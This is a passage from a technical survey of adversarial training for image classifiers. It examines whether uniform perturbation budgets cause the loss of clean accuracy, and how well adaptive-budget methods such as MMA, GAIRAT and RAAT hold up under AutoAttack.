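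$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \text{people give } x+\Delta \text{ a different class}\}$$

A training budget above ε\*(x) teaches the model to ignore a real change of class. A budget below it avoids this, but leaves the model exposed to larger changes that don't affect the label, such as an even shift in brightness. No single number handles both kinds of change, because the norm doesn't measure similarity the way people do. Adaptive budgets can correct the size of each ball but not its shape. Finding ε\*(x) is also hard. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always agrees with people's labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

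### Do training images cross the boundary?

The objection to uniform training holds only if such label changes happen during training at the usual budgets. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021) argue in *Calibrated Adversarial Training* that they do. They use the standard budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. They separate the training loss into a part from perturbed images that keep their true label and a part from those that have crossed into another class. The second part works like mislabelled data, because the model is trained to call an image a cat when it no longer shows one. This would explain why larger budgets reduce clean accuracy, but they support it with a diagram and don't count how many training images cross or ask people to check any.

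Their remedy uses a second network to adjust the perturbation pixel by pixel, multiplying each part by a number between 0 and 1. On MNIST, the network weakened the changes to the digit and left those to the background almost intact, which suggests that it preserves what the image shows. On CIFAR-10, one setting raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9% and its accuracy against twenty-step PGD from 52.9% to 54.1%, but lowered its accuracy against the C&W attack from 50.9% to 50.4%.

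However, the second network has no access to the true label of a perturbed image. Its training rewards it when the model being trained gives the original answer, so it learns to weaken perturbations that fool the model, whether or not they would fool a person. The circularity objection to IAAT also applies here. The higher accuracy could come from removing mislabelled images or from milder attacks.

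### How people label attacked photographs

The best evidence at the standard budget comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a very large network on real and computer-generated CIFAR-10 images. It reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% against AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. They then asked people to label the 2,629 attacked test images that the network had misclassified.

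The three human raters were members of the research team. Each chose one of the ten classes for every image, with high or low confidence, and later labelled the unattacked versions. The language model GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 10,000 test images (7.3%) were invalid.

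In 39% of the invalid images, about 280, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object. So the attack turned roughly 3% of the test set into images of another class.

The raters were right about 64% of the time on the 2,629 attacked images. Their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be at most 90.46%, which assumes they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly. The attack didn't cause all of their errors. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so they also got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong. The network tends to fail on photographs that are hard to recognise even without the attack.

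Bartoldson and colleagues compare the human figure with a forecast of how far more computing power could take robust accuracy. They fitted the loss of their networks to a formula:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The formula assumes that generated images are as good as real ones. As the network and the dataset grow, the first two terms approach zero and the loss approaches E, estimated at 0.48. Their conversion from loss to accuracy, 1.2575 − 0.7496L, then gives 89.8%, very close to human accuracy.

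The agreement may be partly luck. A second version of their formula puts E at 0.52, which converts to 86.8% in the same way. Both estimates are long extrapolations from networks with robust accuracy in the seventies or lower. They also describe only one family of networks trained in one way, so a different method might have a different ceiling. Reaching human performance with this method would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations by their estimate, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record model.

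The 7.3% is also uncertain and could be too high or too low. Only three colleagues labelled the tiny photographs, and they may have failed to recognise some of the 727 images even without an attack. But AutoAttack looks for images that change the network's answer, not for images like those Tramèr and colleagues made, which change people's answers but not the network's. More balls could therefore contain an unrecognisable image than this study found.

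If the estimate is roughly right, the usual budget is too large for some photographs, and training on their perturbed versions could do harm. Bartoldson and colleagues show one such case from training, a horse that ten-step PGD made look partly like a dog, but they don't measure how common these cases are. They also tested only 8/255, so their results don't show how much smaller the budgets for these images should be.

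The results are evidence against methods that shrink the budget whenever an attack succeeds. Of the 2,629 images that fooled the network, 1,902 (72%) were still valid, so the network was at fault. A smaller budget would no longer have required it to classify those images correctly. The share would probably be higher for the much weaker networks on which researchers usually test adaptive methods.

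### Definitions of robustness that follow the data

Some theorists define robustness without a uniform ε. Under the usual robust loss, a classifier makes an error at x if it mislabels any point within ε of x. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, construct cases in which the classifier that minimises this loss differs drastically from the most accurate one. Their adaptive robust loss replaces ε with a distance that depends on the distribution's margin at x, which is how far x lies from points where another label is correct. If the classifier's label changes only beyond that distance, the change may be justified and doesn't count as an error.

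The true distribution is unknown, so they also define a version that can be calculated from a training set. This version leads to a form of data augmentation that surrounds each example with extra copies, which spread further when examples of other classes are further away. They prove that when every point has one correct label, the augmentation preserves the consistency of nearest-neighbour classification, meaning that the classifier's error still approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows. The result does not guarantee any particular level of robustness. Their experiments used synthetic data and datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection often used to test learning algorithms.

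Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, also in 2021, defined an ideal classifier instead of a loss. Wherever data can occur, their neighbourhood-preserving classifier matches the Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable class at each point and so makes the fewest possible errors. Everywhere else, it copies the label of the nearest point where data can occur. It is therefore as accurate as the Bayes classifier, and they argue that it has the largest robust regions of any classifier with that accuracy. They also prove that, under certain conditions, some simple methods, including nearest neighbours, approach it as the amount of data grows.

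When the classes don't overlap, this is the same classifier that Yang and colleagues use in their proof. It protects every image against changes of up to half the distance to the nearest image of another class, and sometimes against larger ones. The adaptive budgets in the four-point example stay within this half-distance limit.

Both definitions would remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy in principle, but they give little reason to use smaller budgets on CIFAR-10. Half the smallest distance between its classes is 27/255, so by this measure every training image could have a budget more than three times the usual 8/255. Yet Bartoldson and colleagues found photographs that people could no longer recognise at 8/255. The definitions depend on where the data lie, and an altered photograph that shows nothing clear may still be closer to the original than to any other image. A method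 for finding the images that need smaller budgets would have to take into account how people see them.

### How far a uniform budget moves the boundary

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) proves a limit on the harm a uniform budget can do when the classes meet. It considers two classes and places no restriction on the classifier's shape, then compares the Bayes classifier with the one that makes the fewest errors under attack at budget ε. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two classifiers is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. If the boundary has corners, the limit is a constant times √ε, so dividing the budget by four only halves it. The paper's examples suggest that neither rate can be improved.

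Suppose the data have one dimension, with class A more common to the left of 0 and class B more common to the right. Without an attack, the best boundary is 0. Under attack, the best boundary is the point where A's density a distance ε to the left equals B's density a distance ε to the right. If A's density falls as fast as B's rises, that point is still 0. If A's density falls three times as fast as B's rises, the boundary moves to ε/2, and the points between 0 and ε/2 get the less likely label.

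The shift reduces clean accuracy less than one might expect from its size, because the two classes are almost equally common close to 0 and choosing the less common one there adds few errors. In this example, the extra clean error grows with the square of ε, so halving the budget would remove three quarters of it.

The theorem gives no figure for 8/255 because its constants depend on the data and the number of dimensions. It also assumes that data can occur everywhere, whereas Yang and colleagues found wide gaps between classes. Morris and colleagues prove a version for finite datasets, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For images with 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, that version would need more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ examples, ignoring constants.

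In the N-FGSM results of de Jorge and colleagues, raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255, then to 12/255 and 16/255, lowered clean accuracy by eight or nine points each time. These losses don't follow the square law of the example, which would put them in the ratio 3:5:7. Either these budgets are too large for an approximation that holds near the boundary, or much of the loss has a cause outside the theory, such as the difficulty of learning a robust classifier from 50,000 images.

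## Is the budget what causes the accuracy loss?

Raising a uniform budget lowers clean accuracy, but this doesn't show that the loss comes from giving every image the same budget. The perturbations could be too large on average, or the training method could handle them badly at any size. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes the widely held view that uniformity causes the loss because requiring the same consistency in the ball around every image complicates the decision boundary, particularly for images near another class. Testing this view requires changing the budgets of some images while keeping everything else the same.

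### Changing the budget of four images in each batch

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on CIFAR-10 in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 with one-step attacks in batches of 128 images. They sorted the images in each batch by the model's confidence, split them into 32 groups of four, and changed one group's budget from 8/255 to 4/255 or 12/255.

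Lowering a group's budget to 4/255 consistently raised clean accuracy. For the least confident group, the gain was 1.06 points. Accuracy also rose by 0.47 points against ten-step PGD and by 0.41 points against the C&W attack, both at 8/255.

The gain in clean accuracy is large for such a small change. Halving the budget of four images in 128 lowers the average budget by only an eighth of a level. In the N-FGSM results of de Jorge and colleagues, lowering every budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by eight points, or two points per level. At that rate, a uniform cut of an eighth of a level should gain about a quarter of a point. The least confident images therefore seem to account for a disproportionate share of the loss.

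Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports standard deviations mostly between 0.1 and 0.4 points in similar ResNet-18 experiments. If Zhao and colleagues' results vary by about as much, the gain in clean accuracy is probably real, but the two gains in robustness could be chance.

Raising the budget for confident images slightly improved robustness and sometimes lowered clean accuracy, while raising it for the least confident images could trigger catastrophic overfitting. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a coarser experiment, which split each batch into four groups and gave one of them a budget of 16/255. Training remained stable when that group contained confident images, but not when it contained the least confident ones.

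If smaller budgets help partly by preventing this collapse, to which one-step training is prone, they may help less with PGD.

### Budgets compared with labels

The images the model is least confident about are mostly ones it misclassifies. A smaller budget might help because the usual perturbation is too large for these images, or because any change that weakens training on misclassified images would help.

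A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues favours the latter explanation. They changed the labels of the least confident images instead of their budgets. Their training already used softened labels, which give every wrong class a small positive weight. They subtracted 0.1 from the weight of the wrong class to which the model gave the highest probability, making that weight slightly negative and pushing the model away from the class. Clean accuracy rose by 1.18 points and accuracy against PGD by 1.40 points, with little change against C&W. The budget change had a larger effect per image, since it affected only four images per batch and the label change affected sixteen. But the label change raised clean accuracy by about as much without reducing any budget.

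Their full method, distribution-aware dynamic guidance, changes both. It sets each image's budget by its confidence rank r in the batch:

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{8}{255} + \frac{2}{255}\left[\tanh(r_i-8)-\tanh(120-r_i)\right]$$

The tanh function switches from −1 to 1 within a few ranks. About eight images at one end of the batch therefore get a budget of roughly 4/255, about eight at the other end get roughly 12/255, and the remaining 112 or so keep the usual 8/255.

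The formula gives the smallest budgets to the lowest ranks, so it matches the written explanation only if rank 1 is the image with the lowest confidence. Zhao and colleagues say they rank images in descending order of confidence, which would give the lowest-confidence images a budget of 12/255. This is probably a mistake in the description, because they found that large budgets for those images can make training collapse, and the full method trained stably.

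The method also adds a smoothing penalty, which discourages the model's outputs from changing between the start and the end of the one-step attack. Removing one component at a time gave these results on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | C&W, 20 steps, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.67% | 60.44% | 49.86% |
| Without adaptive budgets | 81.70% | 59.54% | 49.58% |
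| Without label adjustment | 80.38% | 58.21% | 50.87% |
| Without smoothing | 84.32% | 58.71% | 49.08% |

Removing the adaptive budgets lowers clean accuracy by 0.97 points, and removing the label adjustment lowers it by 2.29. Including the smoothing penalty also lowers clean accuracy, by 1.65 points, more than the adaptive budgets add. As a result, the full method is only 0.21 points more accurate on clean images than TDAT, the uniform-budget method that Zhao and colleagues based their experiments on, and the two methods are equally accurate against AutoAttack.

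The comparison without adaptive budgets is unusually informative because the rule raises about as many budgets as it lowers. The average stays within 0.03 levels of 8/255, so milder attacks overall can't explain the 0.97-point difference. However, the smoothing penalty gives extra weight to images with small budgets, using a fraction that becomes zero divided by zero when all budgets are equal. The version without adaptive budgets must therefore use a different penalty, presumably one without the extra weight. In other tests by Zhao and colleagues, increasing that weight lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. If the version without adaptive budgets does omit the weight, the comparison understates what adaptive budgets do for clean accuracy and overstates what they do for robustness.

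The scores above come from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy against PGD. At the end of training, clean accuracy was 1.28 points higher with adaptive budgets than without them, but accuracy against PGD was 0.09 points lower.

One point is a small part of the total loss. Teymourian and colleagues' network lost 13.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 through adversarial training. But Zhao and colleagues' rule changes the budgets of only about an eighth of the images, and a rule that changed more of them might recover more accuracy.

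### Raising the budget for every image

The size of a uniform budget matters. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, tested this with ReBAT, a method that treats adversarial training as a game between the model's trainer and the attacker and tries to keep the two in balance. ReBAT averages the model's parameters over many training steps and lowers the learning rate more gently than usual. It can also strengthen the attack by raising the uniform budget from 8/255 to 10/255 after the first cut in the learning rate.

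| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ReBAT, 8/255 throughout | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| ReBAT, 10/255 later in training | 77.57% | 50.91% |
| ReBAT with RPAT, 8/255 throughout | 82.63% | 51.00% |
| ReBAT with RPAT, 10/255 later in training | 79.25% | 51.25% |

For ReBAT alone, two extra levels lowered clean accuracy by 4.52 points and raised accuracy against AutoAttack by only 0.19 points. The clean accuracy loss of about 2.3 points per level is similar to the loss in the N-FGSM experiments.

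Adding RPAT, a penalty described below, reduced the accuracy loss to 3.38 points. The accuracy lost with a larger budget therefore depends on how the model trains on the perturbed images.

### Smaller budgets near the boundary

Wang and colleagues studied correctly classified images that lie very close to the decision boundary. They counted an image as a boundary image if an attack with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size, could make the model misclassify it. In their baseline, they left misclassified images unperturbed during training, so the experiment tests the treatment of boundary images separately from the treatment of misclassified ones.

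They then lowered the budget for boundary images to 0.8/255 or to zero. This hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Lowering the budget for all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

Supporters of adaptive budgets predict the first result, because they think a full-sized perturbation of an image near the boundary is largely wasted. The second result is less surprising, because the other images are the ones on which the model can learn to resist an attack. If few images lie within 0.8/255 of the boundary at any moment, changing their budgets can't affect robustness much either way, which may also partly explain the contrast.

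Wang and colleagues used this finding to develop robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), which uses a perturbation budget of 0.8/255 for boundary images and 8/255 for other correctly classified images. Under the loss as they write it, misclassified images also get 0.8/255, because the model fails the same test on them as on boundary images.

RAAT also adds a second term to the loss. RAAT attacks two randomly cropped or flipped versions of a photograph and blends the results. The term trains the model to match its prediction for this blend to its predictions for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions.

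On CIFAR-10, RAAT raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its accuracy against AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy barely changed, from 87.49% to 87.54%, while accuracy against AutoAttack rose from 50.96% to 51.76%. Wang and colleagues found that each component of RAAT improved both kinds of accuracy when used alone, so the small budgets account for only part of these gains. Even when every boundary image gets a tenth of the budget, most of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training is not recovered.

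### Better accuracy at the same budget

Several methods improve clean accuracy by changing other parts of training while keeping the same budget for every image. Such changes should help little if the uniform budget caused most of the accuracy loss.

Wang and Liu developed robust perception adversarial training (RPAT) from a measurement of how far an attack moved the model's output scores from their values on the clean image. In a PGD-trained network, the scores moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that the network was trained too hard to ignore perturbations of the images where the attack succeeded, and that this puts the decision boundary in the wrong place.

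A simpler explanation for the small changes in scores could be that these images were already near the boundary. An image near the boundary needs only a small change to end up in another class, while an image with very confident scores can keep its class even after a large change.

The proposed remedy can work whichever explanation is right. RPAT asks the scores to change steadily along the line from the clean image to the attacked one. If z(x) is the vector of scores for a clean image, x′ is the attacked image and x̃ is the midpoint between them, the loss is

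$$L = \mathrm{CE}(x',y) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(2[z(\tilde x)-z(x)],\ 2[z(x')-z(\tilde x)]\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss and MSE is the mean squared difference. If the attack lowers an image's score for "cat" from 4 to 2, a score of 3 at the midpoint incurs no penalty. The budget is 8/255 for every image.

Wang and Liu report the same baseline scores as Wang and colleagues, so their results are easy to compare. The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks, including some trained with a consistency method to give similar predictions for two attacked versions of the same photograph.

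| Method | Budget | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Uniform | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| PGD training with RPAT | Uniform | 83.20% | 48.00% | 58.22% | 24.88% |
| Consistency training | Uniform | 83.42% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| Consistency training with RPAT | Uniform | 84.12% | 48.98% | 60.33% | 26.31% |
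| RAAT | 0.8/255 or 8/255 | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |

Consistency training with RPAT beats RAAT on both measures and both datasets while using a uniform budget. It also beats RAAT on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where its clean accuracy is 49.74% compared with RAAT's 46.77%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 18.84% compared with 17.88%. Smaller budgets might improve the combined method further, but they aren't necessary to match RAAT's results.

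RPAT doesn't help every method. When Wang and Liu added it to MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.93% to 75.44%.

*Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) finds that adversarial training moves the boundary further away than necessary in certain directions, which lowers clean accuracy. To limit this, the method adds deliberately mislabelled "helper" examples to training. Liang and colleagues describe the same excess and observe that a larger budget produces it for more images, especially those near the boundary. So the budget may well contribute to the accuracy loss, even where there are other ways to reduce that loss.

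The 2022 code release *Helper-based Adversarial Training* lists clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as 84.90% at a budget of 8/255 and 79.30% at 12/255, a loss of 5.6 points. With N-FGSM, de Jorge and colleagues lost 9.3 points over the same range. The networks and training settings differ, but the comparison again suggests that the same increase in budget does not always reduce accuracy by the same amount.

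The method does less well against AutoAttack. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues list its clean accuracy as 59.19% and its accuracy against AutoAttack as 23.75%, compared with 56.56% and 25.02% for their own PGD training. Some of its extra clean accuracy may therefore come from reduced robustness.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, change the update to the model's parameters instead of the perturbations. In every batch they calculate three possible updates:

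- one that lowers the loss on clean images;
- one that lowers the loss on attacked images;
- one that lowers the loss on attacked images after a small, harmful change to the model's own parameters, a technique called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

ExGrad takes a tiny trial step along each of three updates and measures how the step changes the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score on the attacked images. It then undoes the steps and combines the updates with weights that add up to 1. The setting R limits how far the weights can depart from an equal mixture. The weights may be negative, and the weight on the clean update soon became negative in nearly every batch.

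The attack budget stays uniform, at 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy against AutoAttack at that budget:

| Data and network | PGD training | AWP | ExGrad, R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 83.00% / 49.12% | 82.62% / 51.07% | 83.75% / 51.25% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.74% / 51.84% | 86.13% / 53.51% | 85.30% / 53.98% |
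| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 53.69% / 24.42% | 53.96% / 25.78% | 57.80% / 27.53% |
| ImageNet-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 75.86% / 44.81% | 73.02% / 43.21% | 73.53% / 45.36% |

On CIFAR-100, ExGrad gains 4.1 points of clean accuracy and 3.1 points against AutoAttack over PGD training, without changing any image's budget. The clean gain is about as large as IAAT's on CIFAR-10. However, ExGrad has lower clean accuracy than PGD training on ImageNet-100 and on the larger CIFAR-10 network, and it takes 1.45 times as long per epoch as AWP.

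Changing the setting R alone shifts clean accuracy by several points. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.2 on the smaller CIFAR-10 network lowered clean accuracy from 83.75% to 79.77%, and accuracy against AutoAttack from 51.25% to 49.96%. A comparison between an adaptive and a uniform method can therefore be off by several points if one of them has better settings.

### More data and larger networks

A larger network improves both clean and robust accuracy with the same budget. When Wang and colleagues replaced a ResNet-18 with a WideResNet-28-10, the clean accuracy of ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.92% to 87.49%, and its accuracy against AutoAttack rose from 46.74% to 50.96%. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 3.4 and 2.3 points.

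Larger networks are usually more accurate after normal training too, so these gains don't narrow the gap between normal and adversarial training by the same amount. The gap does seem to shrink, though. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy, compared with 13.6 for the smaller network of Teymourian and colleagues, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

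Extra training images help robustness even more. In the helper-based release, the best ResNet-18 trained without extra images has 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% robust accuracy at 8/255. A close variant of that network trained with extra images reached 86.86% and 57.09%.

Leaderboard results show the same progress. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists a 2021 network by Gowal and colleagues with 66.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack at 8/255, and a 2023 network of the same design by Zekai Wang and colleagues with 70.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues' very large network, which also learned from generated images, then reached 73.71%. Its clean accuracy was 93.68%, slightly higher than that of Teymourian and colleagues' small network without adversarial training. A normally trained network of the same size, trained on the same data, would probably do better still, but a standard budget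 of 8/255 evidently doesn't prevent high clean accuracy.

A simple mathematical model shows how a shortage of data could produce a conflict that looks like the fault of the budget. Wang and colleagues use a problem that Schmidt and colleagues introduced in 2018. The data have d dimensions and two classes, one centred on a point θ and the other on −θ, with random Gaussian noise around each centre. For suitable amounts of noise, a single labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error on clean data. But no learning method can do much better than guessing under attack if the number of examples n satisfies

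$$n \le c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

where c is a constant. Halving the budget reduces this threshold to a quarter.

Later work by Alayrac and colleagues showed that one labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to ε²√d are enough to reduce the error under attack to 1%. The error on clean data is then also at most 1%, because an attacker can leave an input unchanged. So in this model, a uniform budget is compatible with high clean accuracy once there is enough data. This result doesn't prove that scarce data causes the loss on photographs, because the model's classes are far simpler and the lower limit applies to errors under attack, not clean errors.

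Wang and colleagues use the result to justify the second term in RAAT's loss. The justification is weak because the theorem requires new, independent examples, and RAAT uses cropped and flipped copies of the training images.

### Matching everything except the budgets

A fair test of whether uniformity causes the accuracy loss would train two models that differ only in how the budgets are distributed among the images. The average budget should match throughout training, because a period of smaller budgets can raise clean accuracy by itself. In experiments by Fakorede and colleagues, training for 80 epochs at a uniform 4/255 accounted for the whole gain in clean accuracy. The labels, the loss and the treatment of misclassified images should match too.

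Earlier comparisons fall short on at least one of these points. Cheng and colleagues gained 7.6 points of clean accuracy from adaptive budgets with the original labels, but those budgets rose from zero to at most the uniform model's 8/255, so their average was lower. Balaji and colleagues controlled better for budget size by also testing smaller uniform budgets. But IAAT trains on misclassified images without an attack, which the uniform models don't do, and this could explain some of its advantage.

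The ablation by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the budget. The runs it compares have the same average budget, schedule and labels, and differ only in the individual budgets and the associated smoothing weight. The gain is about one point, compared with four to eight points in less controlled comparisons, which suggests that milder attacks, softer treatment of mistakes or both account for much of the difference. However, the ablation covers only one rule for setting budgets, tested with one-step training on one network.

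Shuffling the budgets, as suggested above for PamaCF's users, would give a cleaner test. Reshuffling an adaptive rule's budgets among the images after each epoch would preserve their average, spread and schedule. Training a third model with every image at that epoch's average budget would show whether varying the budgets helps at all.

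## Do the gains survive strong attacks at the full budget?

Most of the evidence that adaptive budgets preserve or improve robustness comes from PGD attacks, and several of the gains shrink or vanish under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, margin-weighted budgets keep an advantage of about two points, and data-adaptive training keeps its higher clean accuracy without losing robustness. MMA training is less robust than uniform training. No AutoAttack result supports the very high scores of customized adversarial training.

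### How PGD can miss an easy attack

PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The formula that Croce and Hein give for this gradient rearranges to

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y)$$

where y is the correct class, z_i is the model's score for class i, and p_i is the probability it gives that class. PGD therefore tries to raise all the wrong classes at once, each in proportion to its probability.

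Suppose a model scores the correct class at 0.5, the runner-up at 0.4 and the other eight classes at 0. The runner-up gets 16% of the weight, so PGD mostly pushes toward the lower-scoring classes. Multiplying every score by 10 leaves the model's decisions unchanged but raises the runner-up's weight to 87%. Multiplying by 2,000 spreads the scores so far apart that the gradient rounds to zero, as described earlier.

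Scores can thus be too close together or too far apart for PGD to work well. When they are too far apart, the gradient can round to zero. Until it does, a small gradient does no harm, because PGD uses only its sign. When the scores are too close together, the problem is the gradient's direction, although people often blame weak gradients in both cases. Taking more steps doesn't fix either problem.

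Croce and Hein found a large gap between attacks on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. The model had 79.67% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, slightly below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, but only 40.22% against the full AutoAttack ensemble.

The C&W attack's loss compares the correct class only with the highest-scoring wrong class, so the attack does not push toward several wrong classes at once. AutoAttack also tries each of nine wrong classes as a target, which helps when the wrong class that scores highest at the start is not the easiest to reach.

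### GAIRAT and MAIL

The best-known false gain in this area came from a method with a uniform budget. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which attacks every image at the same ε but gives some images more weight in the loss. Its argument is that even large networks can't fit all the perturbed images, so they should concentrate on those near the decision boundary. GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps, out of at most K, that the image withstands. One version of the weight is

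$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\right]$$

With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image the model already misclassifies has a weight of almost 1, one that withstands five steps has 0.5, and one that withstands all ten has 0.00005. The algorithm then rescales the weights within each batch. The most robust images have almost no effect on training, whereas margin-weighted training gives them the largest budgets.

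In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and multiplied the model's scores by 10 when preparing the attack. Accuracy against twenty-step PGD fell from the published 53.76% to 43.89%. A stronger PGD attack, with 40 steps and five restarts, lowered it to 43.27%. The same scaling made PGD weaker against a standard adversarially trained model, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. When each model is attacked with the scaling that lowers its accuracy most, GAIRAT is less robust than the standard adversarially trained model.

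Hitaj and colleagues explain that multiplying the scores strengthens the gradient, and they cite Croce and Hein's experiment on the Atzmon model. But that experiment divided the scores, because the Atzmon model's were too far apart. GAIRAT's scores are probably too close together. Its training gives almost no weight to images that already withstand the attack, so it does little to push their scores further apart.

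GAIRAT's published 59% accuracy against AutoAttack came from a model trained with extra images. A uniform-budget model by Carmon and colleagues, who introduced those images, scored 59.53% in Croce and Hein's tests.

MAIL (Liu et al., 2021) also weights the loss without changing the budgets. It measures an image's margin by the gap between the model's output for the correct class and its highest output for any other class, instead of counting PGD steps. Its results show the same pattern as GAIRAT's, but less strongly.

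### Six methods on one network

*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* compares these methods on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-34-10 and attacks at 8/255. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains the model to withstand small harmful changes to its parameters.

| Method | Training budget | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
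| Standard adversarial training | Uniform | 86.21% | 56.12% | 54.95% | 51.92% |
| GAIRAT | Uniform | 85.41% | 60.76% | 45.02% | 42.29% |
| MAIL | Uniform | 86.81% | 60.49% | 51.45% | 47.11% |
| AWP | Uniform | 85.36% | 58.04% | 55.92% | 53.92% |
| MMA training | Adaptive | 86.29% | 57.12% | 57.59% | 44.52% |
| Margin-weighted | Adaptive | 86.82% | 59.18% | 57.36% | 54.16% |
| Margin-weighted with AWP | Adaptive | 87.61% | 61.56% | 58.54% | 56.02% |

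Among the methods without AWP, GAIRAT is the best against PGD and the worst against AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack score is close to the one Hitaj and colleagues found by making a single change to PGD.

Fakorede and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone. It lowered GAIRAT's accuracy to 52.32%, while PGD, which has full access to the model, lowered it only to 60.76%. An attack with less information should not do better, which suggests that PGD is failing. The same happened with MAIL, whose accuracy under SPSA was 59.25%. For standard, MMA and margin-weighted training, SPSA was weaker than PGD.

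### MMA training loses its gain

MMA training sets each image's budget to its estimated margin. Its accuracy is one point higher than that of standard adversarial training against PGD, but more than seven points lower against AutoAttack. MMA had passed the SPSA test, so passing that test does not guarantee robustness.

Croce and Hein's results suggest this happened because MMA training protected images mainly against the class that an ordinary attack tries first, which would also explain its high score against C&W. They tested Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with several versions of Auto-PGD. Its accuracy was 50.12% against the cross-entropy loss and 50.26% against the difference of logits ratio, which is unaffected by the scale of the scores, so a bad scale can't be the explanation. When the attack aimed at each wrong class in turn, accuracy fell to 41.74%. Aiming at each class lowered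 the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model only from 46.03% to 44.28%.

Under the full AutoAttack ensemble, Ding and colleagues' MMA model had 41.44% accuracy and Mądry and colleagues' uniform-budget model had 44.04%. The MMA model's clean accuracy was also lower, at 84.36% compared with 87.14%. Published PGD scores for MMA training differ by about ten points, but these two AutoAttack evaluations are only three points apart, and in both, MMA training is less robust than uniform training.

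MMA training did better on MNIST. At a budget of 0.3, its accuracy against AutoAttack was 91.40%, compared with 88.50% for Mądry and colleagues' model. TRADES, which uses a uniform budget, reached about 92.8%.

### Margin-weighted budgets keep most of theirs

Margin-weighted training gives larger budgets to images that the model classifies confidently. It beats standard training by 3.06 points against PGD and by 2.24 points against AutoAttack, so about a quarter of the gain measured with PGD disappears under the stronger attack.

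The rest of the gain looks real. On a ResNet-18, accuracy against AutoAttack rose from 47.95% to 49.96% on CIFAR-10, from 45.94% to 49.73% on SVHN and from 17.91% to 19.75% on Tiny ImageNet. Fakorede and colleagues averaged three runs and reported standard deviations below 0.3 points. The wide network also improved from 58.52% to 61.09% against AutoAttack with a Euclidean budget of 128/255, a type of perturbation it had not trained on.

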